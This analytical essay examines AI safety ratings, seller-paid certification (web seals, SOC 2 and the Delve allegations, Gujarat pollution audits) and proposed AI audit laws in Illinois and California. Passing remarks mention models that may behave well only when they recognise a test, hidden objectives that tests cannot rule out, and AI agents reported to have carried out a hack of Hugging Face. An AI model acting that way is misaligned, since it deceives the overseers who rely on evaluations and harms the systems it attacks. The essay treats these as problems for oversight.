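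The choice of weights seems to matter less, as it does for ESG ratings. The AI Safety Index gives information sharing the same weight as existential safety, where the best grade was a D+. If a buyer instead weighted existential safety at 50% and the other five domains at 10% each, the published letter grades would put Anthropic's score lower, at about 2.1, and OpenAI's at about 1.8, but the top four companies would stay in the same order. Anthropic leads in five of the six domains, so it would stay first under almost any weights.

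Anthropic may lead because it is better in most domains, but the rater effect that Berg and colleagues found in ESG ratings may also contribute. Outsiders can't test for this effect without the individual grades.

### Who uses the ratings

The raters want people to use their work. The Future of Life Institute hopes to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". MLCommons lists informing purchasers among its aims, and its *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* describes the grades as ready for organisations to use in their decisions. Stelling and colleagues suggest that investors could use framework scores to judge their exposure to AI risks. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) describes the institute's index as more useful for checking a vendor's governance than for ranking products.

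These hopes and recommendations don't show that a score has decided a sale. A tender that required a minimum grade, or an insurance premium that fell when a developer's grade rose, would be much better evidence. The best-documented users of the ratings so far are policymakers. According to Wan and colleagues, the first Transparency Index, from 2023, contributed to the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress.

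The Transparency Index provides some indirect evidence of demand from business customers. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers need to know more about a model because they take on some of its risks. But four companies are a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39. Another developer declined to take part because it thought such transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses.

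The Transparency Index has changed what companies disclose. For the 2024 edition, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and some set up internal procedures to prepare their reports. In 2025, the index prompted several companies to describe how they protect their models from theft. At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues found no public information about such protections from 11 of 16 companies. A year later, 8 of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index disclosed enough to earn the point for this indicator, though they may already have had the protections in place.

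The effect has not lasted everywhere. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies willing to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The average score also fell, from 58 to 41, though the researchers had made some questions stricter and replaced many others. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues think such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one. If so, the index puts mild pressure on companies to avoid embarrassment, but customers are not yet paying for a better score.

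The AI Safety Index is harder to connect with changes in practice. xAI stopped answering the index's survey. Meta's grade rose, and the Future of Life Institute noted the company's fuller safety framework among the improvements. But several companies published or updated frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so Meta might have done the same without the index.

### Rating documents or testing models

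Raters rely on documents because outsiders can rarely see anything else. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published, partly because this lets each company control its own score. They consider this fair because the companies made their promises in public. A California law also allows fines of up to $1 million for large developers that violate their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that writes only that it "may consider" a pause in development has not made an enforceable promise.

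The objection is that companies can score well on these ratings by writing well. After the first round of scoring for the Transparency Index, companies could respond to their results and clarify or add to their disclosures. Their scores rose by an average of almost 10 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. The companies probably changed little about how they build models in those few weeks. The increase is a success for an index of disclosure, but a buyer who took the score as a measure of safety would wrongly conclude that safety had improved.

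Stelling and colleagues accept much of this criticism. Besides underrating companies with brief policies, their method may overrate companies that write detailed promises and break them. xAI, for instance, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. The method also can't detect when a company has set a danger threshold too high to be useful.

Tests avoid this problem but have others. AILuminate uses single questions that a fairly ordinary user might ask. Stanford HAI reports that nearly every system did worse when MLCommons deliberately attacked the safeguards, but the results don't name the systems. Each grade also applies to only one product. Google's small Gemma 2 model got "Very Good" and its much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro got "Good", so a buyer would need the grade for the exact model in the contract.

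Averages can hide the result that a buyer most needs. On HELM Safety, a set of five tests from Stanford, most models from 2024 and 2025 average between 0.90 and 0.98. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists xAI's Grok 4 at 0.84 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.97. On HarmBench, the test with the widest spread, Grok 4 got 0.40 and Claude got 0.92. Their averages are closer because Grok 4 scored high on the other four tests, as almost every model does.

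Tests can't show whether a company protects its whistleblowers or who has the authority to stop a release, so document-based ratings remain useful for those questions, but they are a poor substitute for testing how well a safeguard works. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help from four models with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost varied more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack the researchers tried, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of two models whose safeguards failed. In the AI Safety Index, published the same month, both companies got a C+ for risk assessment, and their overall scores were only 0.27 points apart.

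## What security certificates show when the seller hires the assessor

A certificate can be based on better evidence than a rating, because an assessor hired by a company usually gets to see the company's internal records and systems. But a company that hires its own assessor can choose a lenient one.

### How the seller-pays model works

Suppose a software company needs a security certificate to win a $300,000 contract, and two assessors each charge $20,000. One passes nearly every company within three weeks, while the other takes four months and fails three in ten. If the customer accepts either certificate, even a company with excellent security will choose the first assessor, because it could lose the contract during the longer wait. The strict assessor then has to relax its assessments or lose business.

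An assessor can be lenient without anyone lying, for example by asking fewer questions and accepting a screenshot where a stricter assessor would ask to see the system. Assessors do have reasons to be careful, since a bad assessment can lose them their licence, their reputation or a lawsuit. But they face these penalties only if someone discovers that the assessment was bad.

Buyers could reward strict assessors if they studied the reports behind the certificates. Sulat's *The $300 million compliance factory that certified nothing* argues that almost nobody does, because a security report can run to 80 pages and many buyers lack the expertise to judge it. This is a blogger's opinion, but a plausible one, because a purchasing official who only has to confirm that a supplier has a certificate gains little by reading the report.

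The seller-pays model survives partly because one assessment can serve hundreds of customers, and no single customer wants to pay for work that all the others will use. The seller also controls access to its own records, so any assessment needs its cooperation, no matter who pays.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade mortgage investments, and many that received top grades later lost most of their value. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a study in which Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one agency paid by companies and one paid by investors. They found that the ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake.

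### Web seals and adverse selection

In the late 1990s, websites began to display seals that were supposed to show visitors they could trust the site with their personal data. The best known came from TRUSTe and BBBOnline. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with seals deserved more trust. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites, gave each sign-up form a new email address, and counted the messages that arrived. The software also installed every program it found on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, combined its results with the seal companies' membership lists for about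 half a million of the most popular sites.

| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnline privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnline privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. One certified company made advertising software that sometimes installed itself without consent and disguised itself as a printer driver. Registering at another certified site brought 485 emails a week.

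TRUSTe members still did worse when Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms. Edelman ran this check because members might have looked worse only because they ran complicated sites, which can fail an automated test in more ways. The difference also remained after Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type of web address. *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011), the later journal version, reports the same main result.

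For a seal to be good news about a site, trustworthy sites must be more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. This follows from Bayes' rule, where *t* means that a site is trustworthy and *s* means that it has a seal:

P(*t* | *s*) = P(*s* | *t*) × P(*t*) / P(*s*)

The seal raises the probability that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

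Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which the sellers who least deserve a certificate want it most. Suppose a seal costs $5,000 a year. A famous shop that customers already trust might earn only $2,000 more by displaying it, while an unknown site that sells its visitors' email addresses might earn $30,000 more. If both can get the seal easily, only the second will buy it. But if the assessor makes applicants stop selling addresses, and checks that they have, the second site would lose its main source of income and wouldn't apply.

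TRUSTe's checks were not strict. It relied mostly on sites' own assessments and on complaints from users. It received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. According to one report, it had revoked two seals in ten years.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of Edelman's study, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to change its policies, practices or website first. Even if accurate, these figures don't help its case much. If all the rejected applicants were untrustworthy by Edelman's measure, TRUSTe would have removed most of the untrustworthy applicants, but about 17% of all applicants would have been untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without a seal.

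A better objection is that SiteAdvisor did not measure what TRUSTe certified. TRUSTe's rules concerned privacy, and a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking them. Edelman replied that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. He was probably right, but if so, some of the fault lay in visitors' misunderstanding of the seal, from which TRUSTe profited.

Edelman suggests that sites can still find a worthless seal worth paying for because some visitors learn slowly, so the good reputation of early members helps later ones. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of members in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. Edelman had to judge past members by their recent behaviour, so this trend is less certain than the main comparison. Microsoft and eBay also displayed the seal, which probably made it look more respectable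 on less reputable sites.

BBBOnline was stricter. It examined applicants in detail and required them to have a satisfactory record as members of their local Better Business Bureau, a business association that handles complaints. Its members look better than average in the table, with three bad sites out of 287, but this could be chance. A random group of the same size would do at least as well about 7% of the time.

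BBBOnline's stricter privacy seal was a commercial failure. BBBOnline had a backlog of applicants and reported only 631 privacy certificates before it stopped accepting new applicants, although its maximum fee was lower than TRUSTe's. Websites could choose between the two seals, and many more chose TRUSTe's, which was easier to get.

### Common Criteria and the seller's choice of test

A seller can also influence a certificate by deciding what the assessor will examine. The Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of computer products, replaced the Orange Book in the late 1990s. Under this standard, the seller writes a security target, which lists the threats the product should resist, the product's security features, and assumptions about how customers will use it. The seller then chooses and pays a licensed laboratory to check the product against this document. A national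 body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate, which other participating countries accept.

Certificates often carry an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7. A higher level means that the laboratory examined the product's security claims more thoroughly, but those claims may be modest. Many buyers wrongly take a higher level to mean a more secure product.

Microsoft obtained a level 4 certificate for its Windows 2000 operating system in 2002. The evaluation followed requirements that the National Security Agency had written to replace class C2 of the Orange Book. These requirements assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and covered only casual or accidental attempts to get past the system's security. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread across the internet by exploiting a flaw in Windows 2000 and its successor. This did not make the certificate false,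 because it did not cover attacks by hostile strangers.

Buyers can limit a seller's freedom to write its own security target by writing the requirements themselves. A protection profile is a common set of requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls, and the American scheme now accepts only evaluations that follow a profile it has approved. The laboratory still works for the seller, but the seller can't leave out the difficult threats. An AI developer that wrote its own security target could include data leaks, leave out weapons misuse, and truthfully advertise that it had passed.

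### SOC 2 reports

Most American software companies that sell to large businesses need a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on the seller's security. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the rules. The accountant issues an opinion rather than a certificate, but many buyers treat a clean report as a pass.

The company describes its systems, lists its security measures (called controls) and signs an attestation that the description is accurate. The auditor designs and runs tests of the controls and writes the conclusions. For a Type I report, the auditor considers whether the controls are well designed at a particular date, and for a Type II report, also tests whether they worked over a period, often several months. The auditor must be independent of whoever set up the controls.

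Preparing for this used to involve months of spreadsheets, so companies such as Delve began selling software that collects the evidence. Two MIT dropouts founded Delve in 2023. It joined the start-up programme Y Combinator and reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

### The accusations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of Delve's customers accused Delve of faking compliance. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, analysed draft reports from a leaked spreadsheet, including 494 SOC 2 reports. The same slightly odd sentence about endpoint security appeared in 493 of them (99.8%), although it should have described each company's own systems. That percentage doesn't measure how much of the reports' text was identical. Some files were tests filled with random letters,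 so fewer than 494 customers were involved.

The auditors' conclusions were more suspicious. In all 259 Type II reports, the auditor stated that they could not test how the company deleted departing customers' data, because no customer had left. Even if each company had a 95% chance of keeping every customer during its audit period, which is generous for a start-up, the chance that all 259 would do so is less than two in a million. All 259 reports also contained the same conclusion about security incidents, with the same word missing. One company had written its own detailed description of its systems, but its report still contained the standard controls and conclusion.

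Delve denied wrongdoing in Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*, and its founders followed with a second reply.

| Subject | What DeepDelver alleges | What Delve replies |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' conclusions | Delve wrote them before any auditor saw the evidence | Licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports |
| Near-identical text | Delve copied a master template | Standard controls and auditors' own templates make overlap normal |
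| Ready-made board minutes and risk assessments | Fake evidence | Starting points that customers must edit |
| Audit firms | They signed without checking | They are independent and accredited |
| The leak | Delve left a spreadsheet open to the public | An attacker posed as a customer and copied company data |

Neither side disputes that Delve gave customers draft reports, and its founders acknowledge that the leaked spreadsheet is theirs. Kaushik, writing as chief executive in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, said the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He announced that it was removing some audit firms from its network and stopping all automation that interacted with audits. Delve also offered customers free repeat audits and moved its discussions with auditors into channels that customers could read.

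Standard templates explain why hundreds of companies would list the same controls, but not why drafts would already contain the results of an auditor's tests. Delve does not address this in its replies. Delve could still be right that auditors did their own work before signing. DeepDelver compared some drafts with the final versions customers had published and found no change except a digital signature. The auditors' working papers, which should record every test, would be much better evidence. The free repeat audits could also help if Delve or its customers published the results.

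Y Combinator dropped Delve, as The Tech reported in April. Several customers, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, said they were moving to rivals, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. These decisions show a loss of confidence, but they don't establish fraud. The founders described an inquiry by outside cybersecurity firms, but it was about how the data leaked. On 12 May, Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A to keep compliance from slowing down* (2026) still called the claims allegations.

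Even if every allegation is true, that would not mean every customer had poor security. Scape, one of the customers, maintained in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls existed and that the open question was whether anyone had verified them. In that case, a buyer would have had no way to tell Scape from a company with the same report and no controls.

DeepDelver's account of being a customer is useful evidence about what sellers want, partly because it reflects badly on the writer's own employer. Delve first asked for $15,000 and came down to $6,000, with a second certification and a penetration test (a simulated attack) included. The employer had no time to rewrite the security policies, so it adopted them knowing they were inaccurate. It also closed deals with the help of a web page that listed security measures it didn't have.

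Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, reports that some large technology companies appear to have accepted Delve documents when they reviewed suppliers. Any buyer with reports from two of these suppliers could have noticed the repeated text by comparing them. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates could face legal liability, which may affect both buyers and sellers.

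### A randomised trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix the seller-pays model comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Starting in 1996, the state required its dirtier factories to hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Under the rules, an audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for inaccurate reports.

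These safeguards had not worked. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical factory studied would have cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking them all. Duflo and colleagues sent independent engineers to measure the same pollutants soon after the auditors' visits. The auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a type of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' figures also clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

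The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial that covered 473 factories. They chose about half at random for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of proper measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning.
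- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more, from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit.

At the other factories, which kept hiring their own auditors, 29% of readings falsely showed pollution within the limit. Under the new system, these false readings fell by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked in both groups at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the factories it was assigned than at those that had hired it. The improvement therefore can't have come only from attracting more honest auditors.

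Higher pay doesn't seem to explain it either. An honest audit cost the auditor about 26,000 rupees more per factory than filling in a form without taking samples, but the average payment rose by only 21,000.

Factories in the reformed group also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the other group, mostly because the dirtiest factories had cut their emissions. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the other group, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limits, so factories near the limits had little reason to improve.

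The trial can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because the researchers introduced the first three parts together. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that this pay had its own effect. Auditors also became more accurate at ordinary factories after an unexpected re-test, so re-testing probably mattered too.

### What carries over to AI

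A similar scheme for AI developers would be easy to finance. A government could charge each developer a fee, pool the money and assign assessors from an approved list. The fees would be tiny compared with the cost of training a leading model. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues raised the money themselves, so the trial doesn't show that an industry will accept such a charge. They also caution that their results may not apply to other sectors.

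Random assignment would be more difficult. Dozens of firms could measure smoke from a boiler, but few can examine a leading AI developer, and some of those already work for its competitors. A developer would reasonably want to reject an assessor with such a conflict. But if it could reject assessors freely, it would soon be choosing its own again, so the scheme would have to limit the number of refusals or require an outside official to approve them.

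Re-tests would have to be more frequent than in Gujarat. If each factory there had a 20% chance of being re-tested, an auditor who falsified readings at ten factories had an 89% chance that engineers would re-test at least one of them. At the same rate, an AI assessor who examined only two developers a year would face a 36% chance. There are so few developers that a government could afford to re-test all of them. American agencies could do this under the testing right in the GSA clause, at least for the models they buy.

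Re-tests also work only where two competent people should get the same answer. The engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' tests with the same methods and equipment, usually within a couple of weeks. Someone could repeat an assessor's test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests if the developer kept the same version available. It would be much harder to decide whether an assessor had been wrong about a company's safety culture, or about a hidden objective that no existing test can rule out. Paying assessors for accuracy on such questions would mostly reward them for agreeing with whoever checked their work.

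Factories in both groups knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their pollution controls that day and switch them off afterwards. A model with evaluation awareness might similarly behave well only during tests, and unannounced tests are not enough to prevent this, because the model may recognise that it is being tested.

More accurate reports reduced pollution because the regulator acted on them. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity at least once to about one in ten of the factories. A buyer can't do that, but it can refuse to sign a contract. If it would buy the same model whatever the report contained, an honest assessor would give the developer no more reason to improve than a lenient one.

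The factories in Gujarat also couldn't switch to an easier scheme, although about 30% of them submitted no audit in a given year. If certification were voluntary, AI developers could choose between schemes, just as websites could get a TRUSTe seal instead of one from BBBOnline. A large buyer could prevent this by naming the scheme in its tender and refusing certificates from assessors that the developer had picked.

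## Certificates and audits for AI systems and developers

AI companies can already buy certificates designed for AI, and two American states have passed laws on AI audits. California and dozens of countries want to make such audits mandatory, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls, according to LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). In most of the schemes, the seller still pays the assessor, but the schemes differ in what the assessor examines and in who loses money when the assessor is wrong.

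| | Who chooses and pays the assessor | What the assessor examines | How often | Who bears the loss if the result is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company | How the company manages its AI work | Every year, with a full reassessment every three | Mostly the customer |
| AIUC-1 | The company | One AI agent and the safeguards around it | Tests every quarter | An insurer, up to a limit, if the company bought cover |
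| Frontier AI auditing (proposed) | The developer, at least at first | The whole developer | Periodic audits and continuous checks | Not settled |
| Illinois act | The developer | Whether the developer follows the act and its own safety framework | Every year from 2028 | Injured people, unless they can sue under other laws |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The company, if it wants an audit | Mostly internal controls | No set frequency | Injured people, unless they win in court |

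### A certificate for the management system

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers a company's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines it uses to run its AI work. The company decides which activities the certificate will cover. It then lists the risks of its AI systems, assesses the systems' effects on people and society, and picks measures to deal with the risks. An annex contains 38 such measures, and the company can leave some out if it gives a reason.

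The company hires a certification body, whose auditors read the company's documents, then interview staff and sample records to check whether they follow the procedures. The certificate lasts three years, with shorter annual audits in between.

The auditors don't have to test a model. Suppose a developer finds that its chatbot answers 5% of requests for help with weapons, records the result, and releases the chatbot after an authorized manager accepts the risk. The developer could keep its certificate, because the standard sets no limit on how often a model may give dangerous answers. A competitor whose chatbot answered 0.1% of the same requests would hold an identical certificate.

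The certificate still has some value, because a company that has to list its AI systems and put someone in charge of each may discover problems that nobody had looked for, and an outsider who samples the records is a better check than an attestation. But Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business all had certificates by the end of 2025, so having one does little to help a buyer choose among leading suppliers. Buyers also need to read the certificate's scope, because a company could certify its customer-support tools and leave out the training of new models.

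If the certificate is wrong, the customer usually bears the loss. The customer's contract is with the seller, and the certification body mainly risks losing its accreditation.

### AIUC-1 and its insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, wrote the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as issuing refunds or editing files. An outside auditor reviews the safeguards and procedures around the agent. Testers also attack the agent, for example by trying to make it reveal another customer's data or promise a refund that the company using it doesn't offer. They repeat the attacks at least every three months, and the certificate lasts a year, so it should be less likely to go out of date than the Pentagon's three-year certificates. A certified company can also buy insurance against losses that its agent causes.

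Critics object that one firm writes the standard, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. The more companies pass, the more certificates and policies the firm can sell, so it has a reason to keep the standard easy. No separate body decides whether the standard is demanding enough.

AIUC has some incentive to certify carefully because it loses money when certified agents fail. TRUSTe collected its fees whether or not its members sent spam, but an insurer that certified careless companies would have to pay their claims. American fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories' product tests in the 1890s for much the same reason.

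However, an insurer's losses only partly match the public's. Suppose that each year an agent has a 2% chance of leaking data, at a cost of $1 million, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping a criminal do $1 billion of damage to strangers. The policy pays up to $10 million per incident.

| Failure | Expected yearly loss to everyone | Expected yearly loss to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Data leak | $20,000 | $20,000 |
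| Damage to strangers | $100,000 | $1,000 |

The damage to strangers is five times as costly as the leak on average, but the insurer has 20 times as much reason to worry about the leak. The insurer would lose even the $1,000 only if the strangers could hold its customer liable. Insurance therefore gives AIUC a strong reason to test for buyer-side safety and a weak one to test for rare disasters. AIUC-1 does include requirements against helping with cyberattacks and weapons, but the fear of claims won't do much to keep them strict.

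The reply also depends on how much of the risk the firm keeps. Specialist underwriters often pass most of it to larger insurers in return for a commission. And if a company buys the certificate without a policy, the firm risks only its reputation. A buyer who relies on this argument should ask what share of certified companies are insured and who would pay the claims.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require explicit insurance for AI risks when they buy from leading developers. They also want governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI from their policies. A company that thinks its general policy already covers its AI agents has little reason to buy separate AI coverage. Two of the paper's co-authors work for AIUC, which could sell more policies if governments took this advice. The advice may still be right, because an insurer that has to price a developer's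 risks has a reason to investigate them.

### Levels of assurance for leading developers

The same paper's main proposal is to examine frontier developers much more deeply, meaning those with systems no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would look at the whole company, because a model can cause harm before any customer uses it, for instance if someone steals it. They would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

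Each audit would have an AI Assurance Level (AAL), which tells readers how much confidence its findings deserve:

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a particular system.
- At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential material, take less on trust and consider risks across the company.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

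Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

The level describes the audit, not the company. A careless developer could get a terrible report from an AAL-2 audit, while a careful one might get a good report at AAL-1. Many buyers already misread Common Criteria levels this way. A tender that asked only for "an AAL-2 audit" would let the careless developer bid, so tenders would also have to specify which findings are good enough.

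Audit findings would expire automatically when the facts behind them changed. Auditors would periodically review matters that change slowly, such as governance, and carry out extra reviews after a major release or serious incident. Automated checks would track day-to-day changes in the product's behavior.

The developer would probably keep paying for the audit, at least at first. To protect auditors' independence in the meantime, the paper proposes that they disclose their financial ties and use standard contract terms, which would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. People who moved between developers and auditors would have to wait before working on an audit. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, much as a non-profit board oversees the auditors of American listed companies.

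It is less clear who would pay for harm caused by a mistaken audit. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, but without a gap in liability. Doing both may be difficult, because an injured person who can't sue the auditor has to recover everything from the developer.

Some of the co-authors belong to METR and Apollo Research, non-profits that already test models for developers. They know from experience what access auditors lack, but their organisations could also get more work if audits became compulsory.

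### Annual audits in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois enacted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, becoming the third state to regulate large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require an annual outside audit (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, these developers must publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an auditor to check that they do.

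A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a "financial interest in the other party". It may pay the auditor, but may not "condition any payment or the amount of any payment on the results".

This prevents the developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, the crudest form of influence. But the developer can still choose a lenient auditor or replace a strict one after a year, as could the factories in Gujarat that hired their own auditors.

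The act gives auditors access to everything "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted documents, though the developer may make them read these on its premises and forbid copies. The auditor's report must describe the developer's internal controls, any important departures from the requirements, and the auditor's own conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, so a hospital or ministry can read the findings without commissioning its own audit.

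The act is weaker on the standard that auditors apply. It lists the subjects that a developer's framework must address but doesn't specify how safe the developer has to be, which gives developers a reason to promise less. A developer that promised to test for weapons misuse once a year and did so would comply, while one that promised monthly tests and ran ten in a year would have to explain the shortfall.

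The audit also doesn't have to cover the separate duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The auditor would check only that the developer had followed its own procedures for handling incidents.

A developer that skips the audit or violates its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties. The act gives injured people no new right to sue, though it leaves their rights under other laws intact. It sets no penalty for an auditor who overlooks a problem.

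### California regulates the auditors first

Two California laws signed in September 2026 set rules for AI auditors but don't require developers to hire one. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets rules for their conduct. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and *AB 1405* (2026) reproduce the texts of the laws along with earlier drafts.

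Both laws allow the seller-pays model. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. AB 1405 bars auditors from work where they have an interest that "would reasonably be expected to impair" their independence, but reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as such an interest.

AB 1405 has more detailed rules about people who move between audit firms and developers. An audit firm can't assign someone to an audit if they worked for the developer on the same subject in the previous 12 months, and no auditor may negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit. An earlier draft would also have stopped auditors from joining the developer for 12 months afterwards. The legislature removed this, so an auditor could apply for a job with the developer the day after finishing, and an auditor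 who hopes to do so has a reason to be lenient.

The legislature also changed what counts as an audit. In an earlier draft of SB 813, an auditor would have assessed whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, reliability and security. The final definition covers "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. This is closer to ISO/IEC 42001, although the state is still supposed to choose IVOs for their ability to assess the risks of AI systems themselves. The definition probably leaves out most voluntary certificates, including AIUC-1, so their auditors wouldn't have to register.

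AB 1405 requires an auditor to disclose what it did not assess and where it lacked evidence or access. These disclosures would help a buyer more than a simple pass would. However, the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require the company to publish it.

The drafts of SB 813 also show how a certificate can shift losses onto victims. An early version would have let developers use certification as a defence in injury lawsuits. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the victim could try to disprove. In the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The change also matters for auditors' honesty, because a developer has much more reason to look for a lenient assessor if a pass protects it in court.

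The laws gave the agency until January 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs and until January 2029 to open the register. California brought these deadlines forward to 1 May and 1 December 2027 in order N-9-26. The ban on selling audits without registration still begins in January 2029.

### The November recommendations

The recommendations Newsom had requested by 16 November appeared on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), they propose that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Demanding standards would fix the main weakness of the Illinois act, which is that a developer can pass by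 keeping modest promises.

SB 53, California's 2025 law on leading developers, lets companies design their own safety practices and helps the government verify their claims. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the thinking behind this approach, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first outlined. The case for it is that companies have much of the expertise, and a state that writes detailed rules too early may entrench ones that don't work, as happened with the Orange Book's security labels. But waiting leaves people unprotected, and a state can set a minimum without prescribing a method. For example, it could limit how many dangerous requests a model may answer under attack and let developers decide how to stay below the limit.

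Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the experts who advised the state also want it to license IVOs and consider assigning them to developers, as researchers assigned auditors to factories in Gujarat. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, who might otherwise stop working with them.

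*California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used $400,000 of AI credits to investigate a hack of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, paid for the credits. This doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI, but an investigator whose subject provides the computing budget may have to stop when the subject decides it has paid enough. A pool funded by all developers would avoid this risk.

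Another recommendation is a surcharge on audit fees to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. The surcharge would do little harm if audits were compulsory, but while they remain voluntary, it would give developers one more reason to avoid them.

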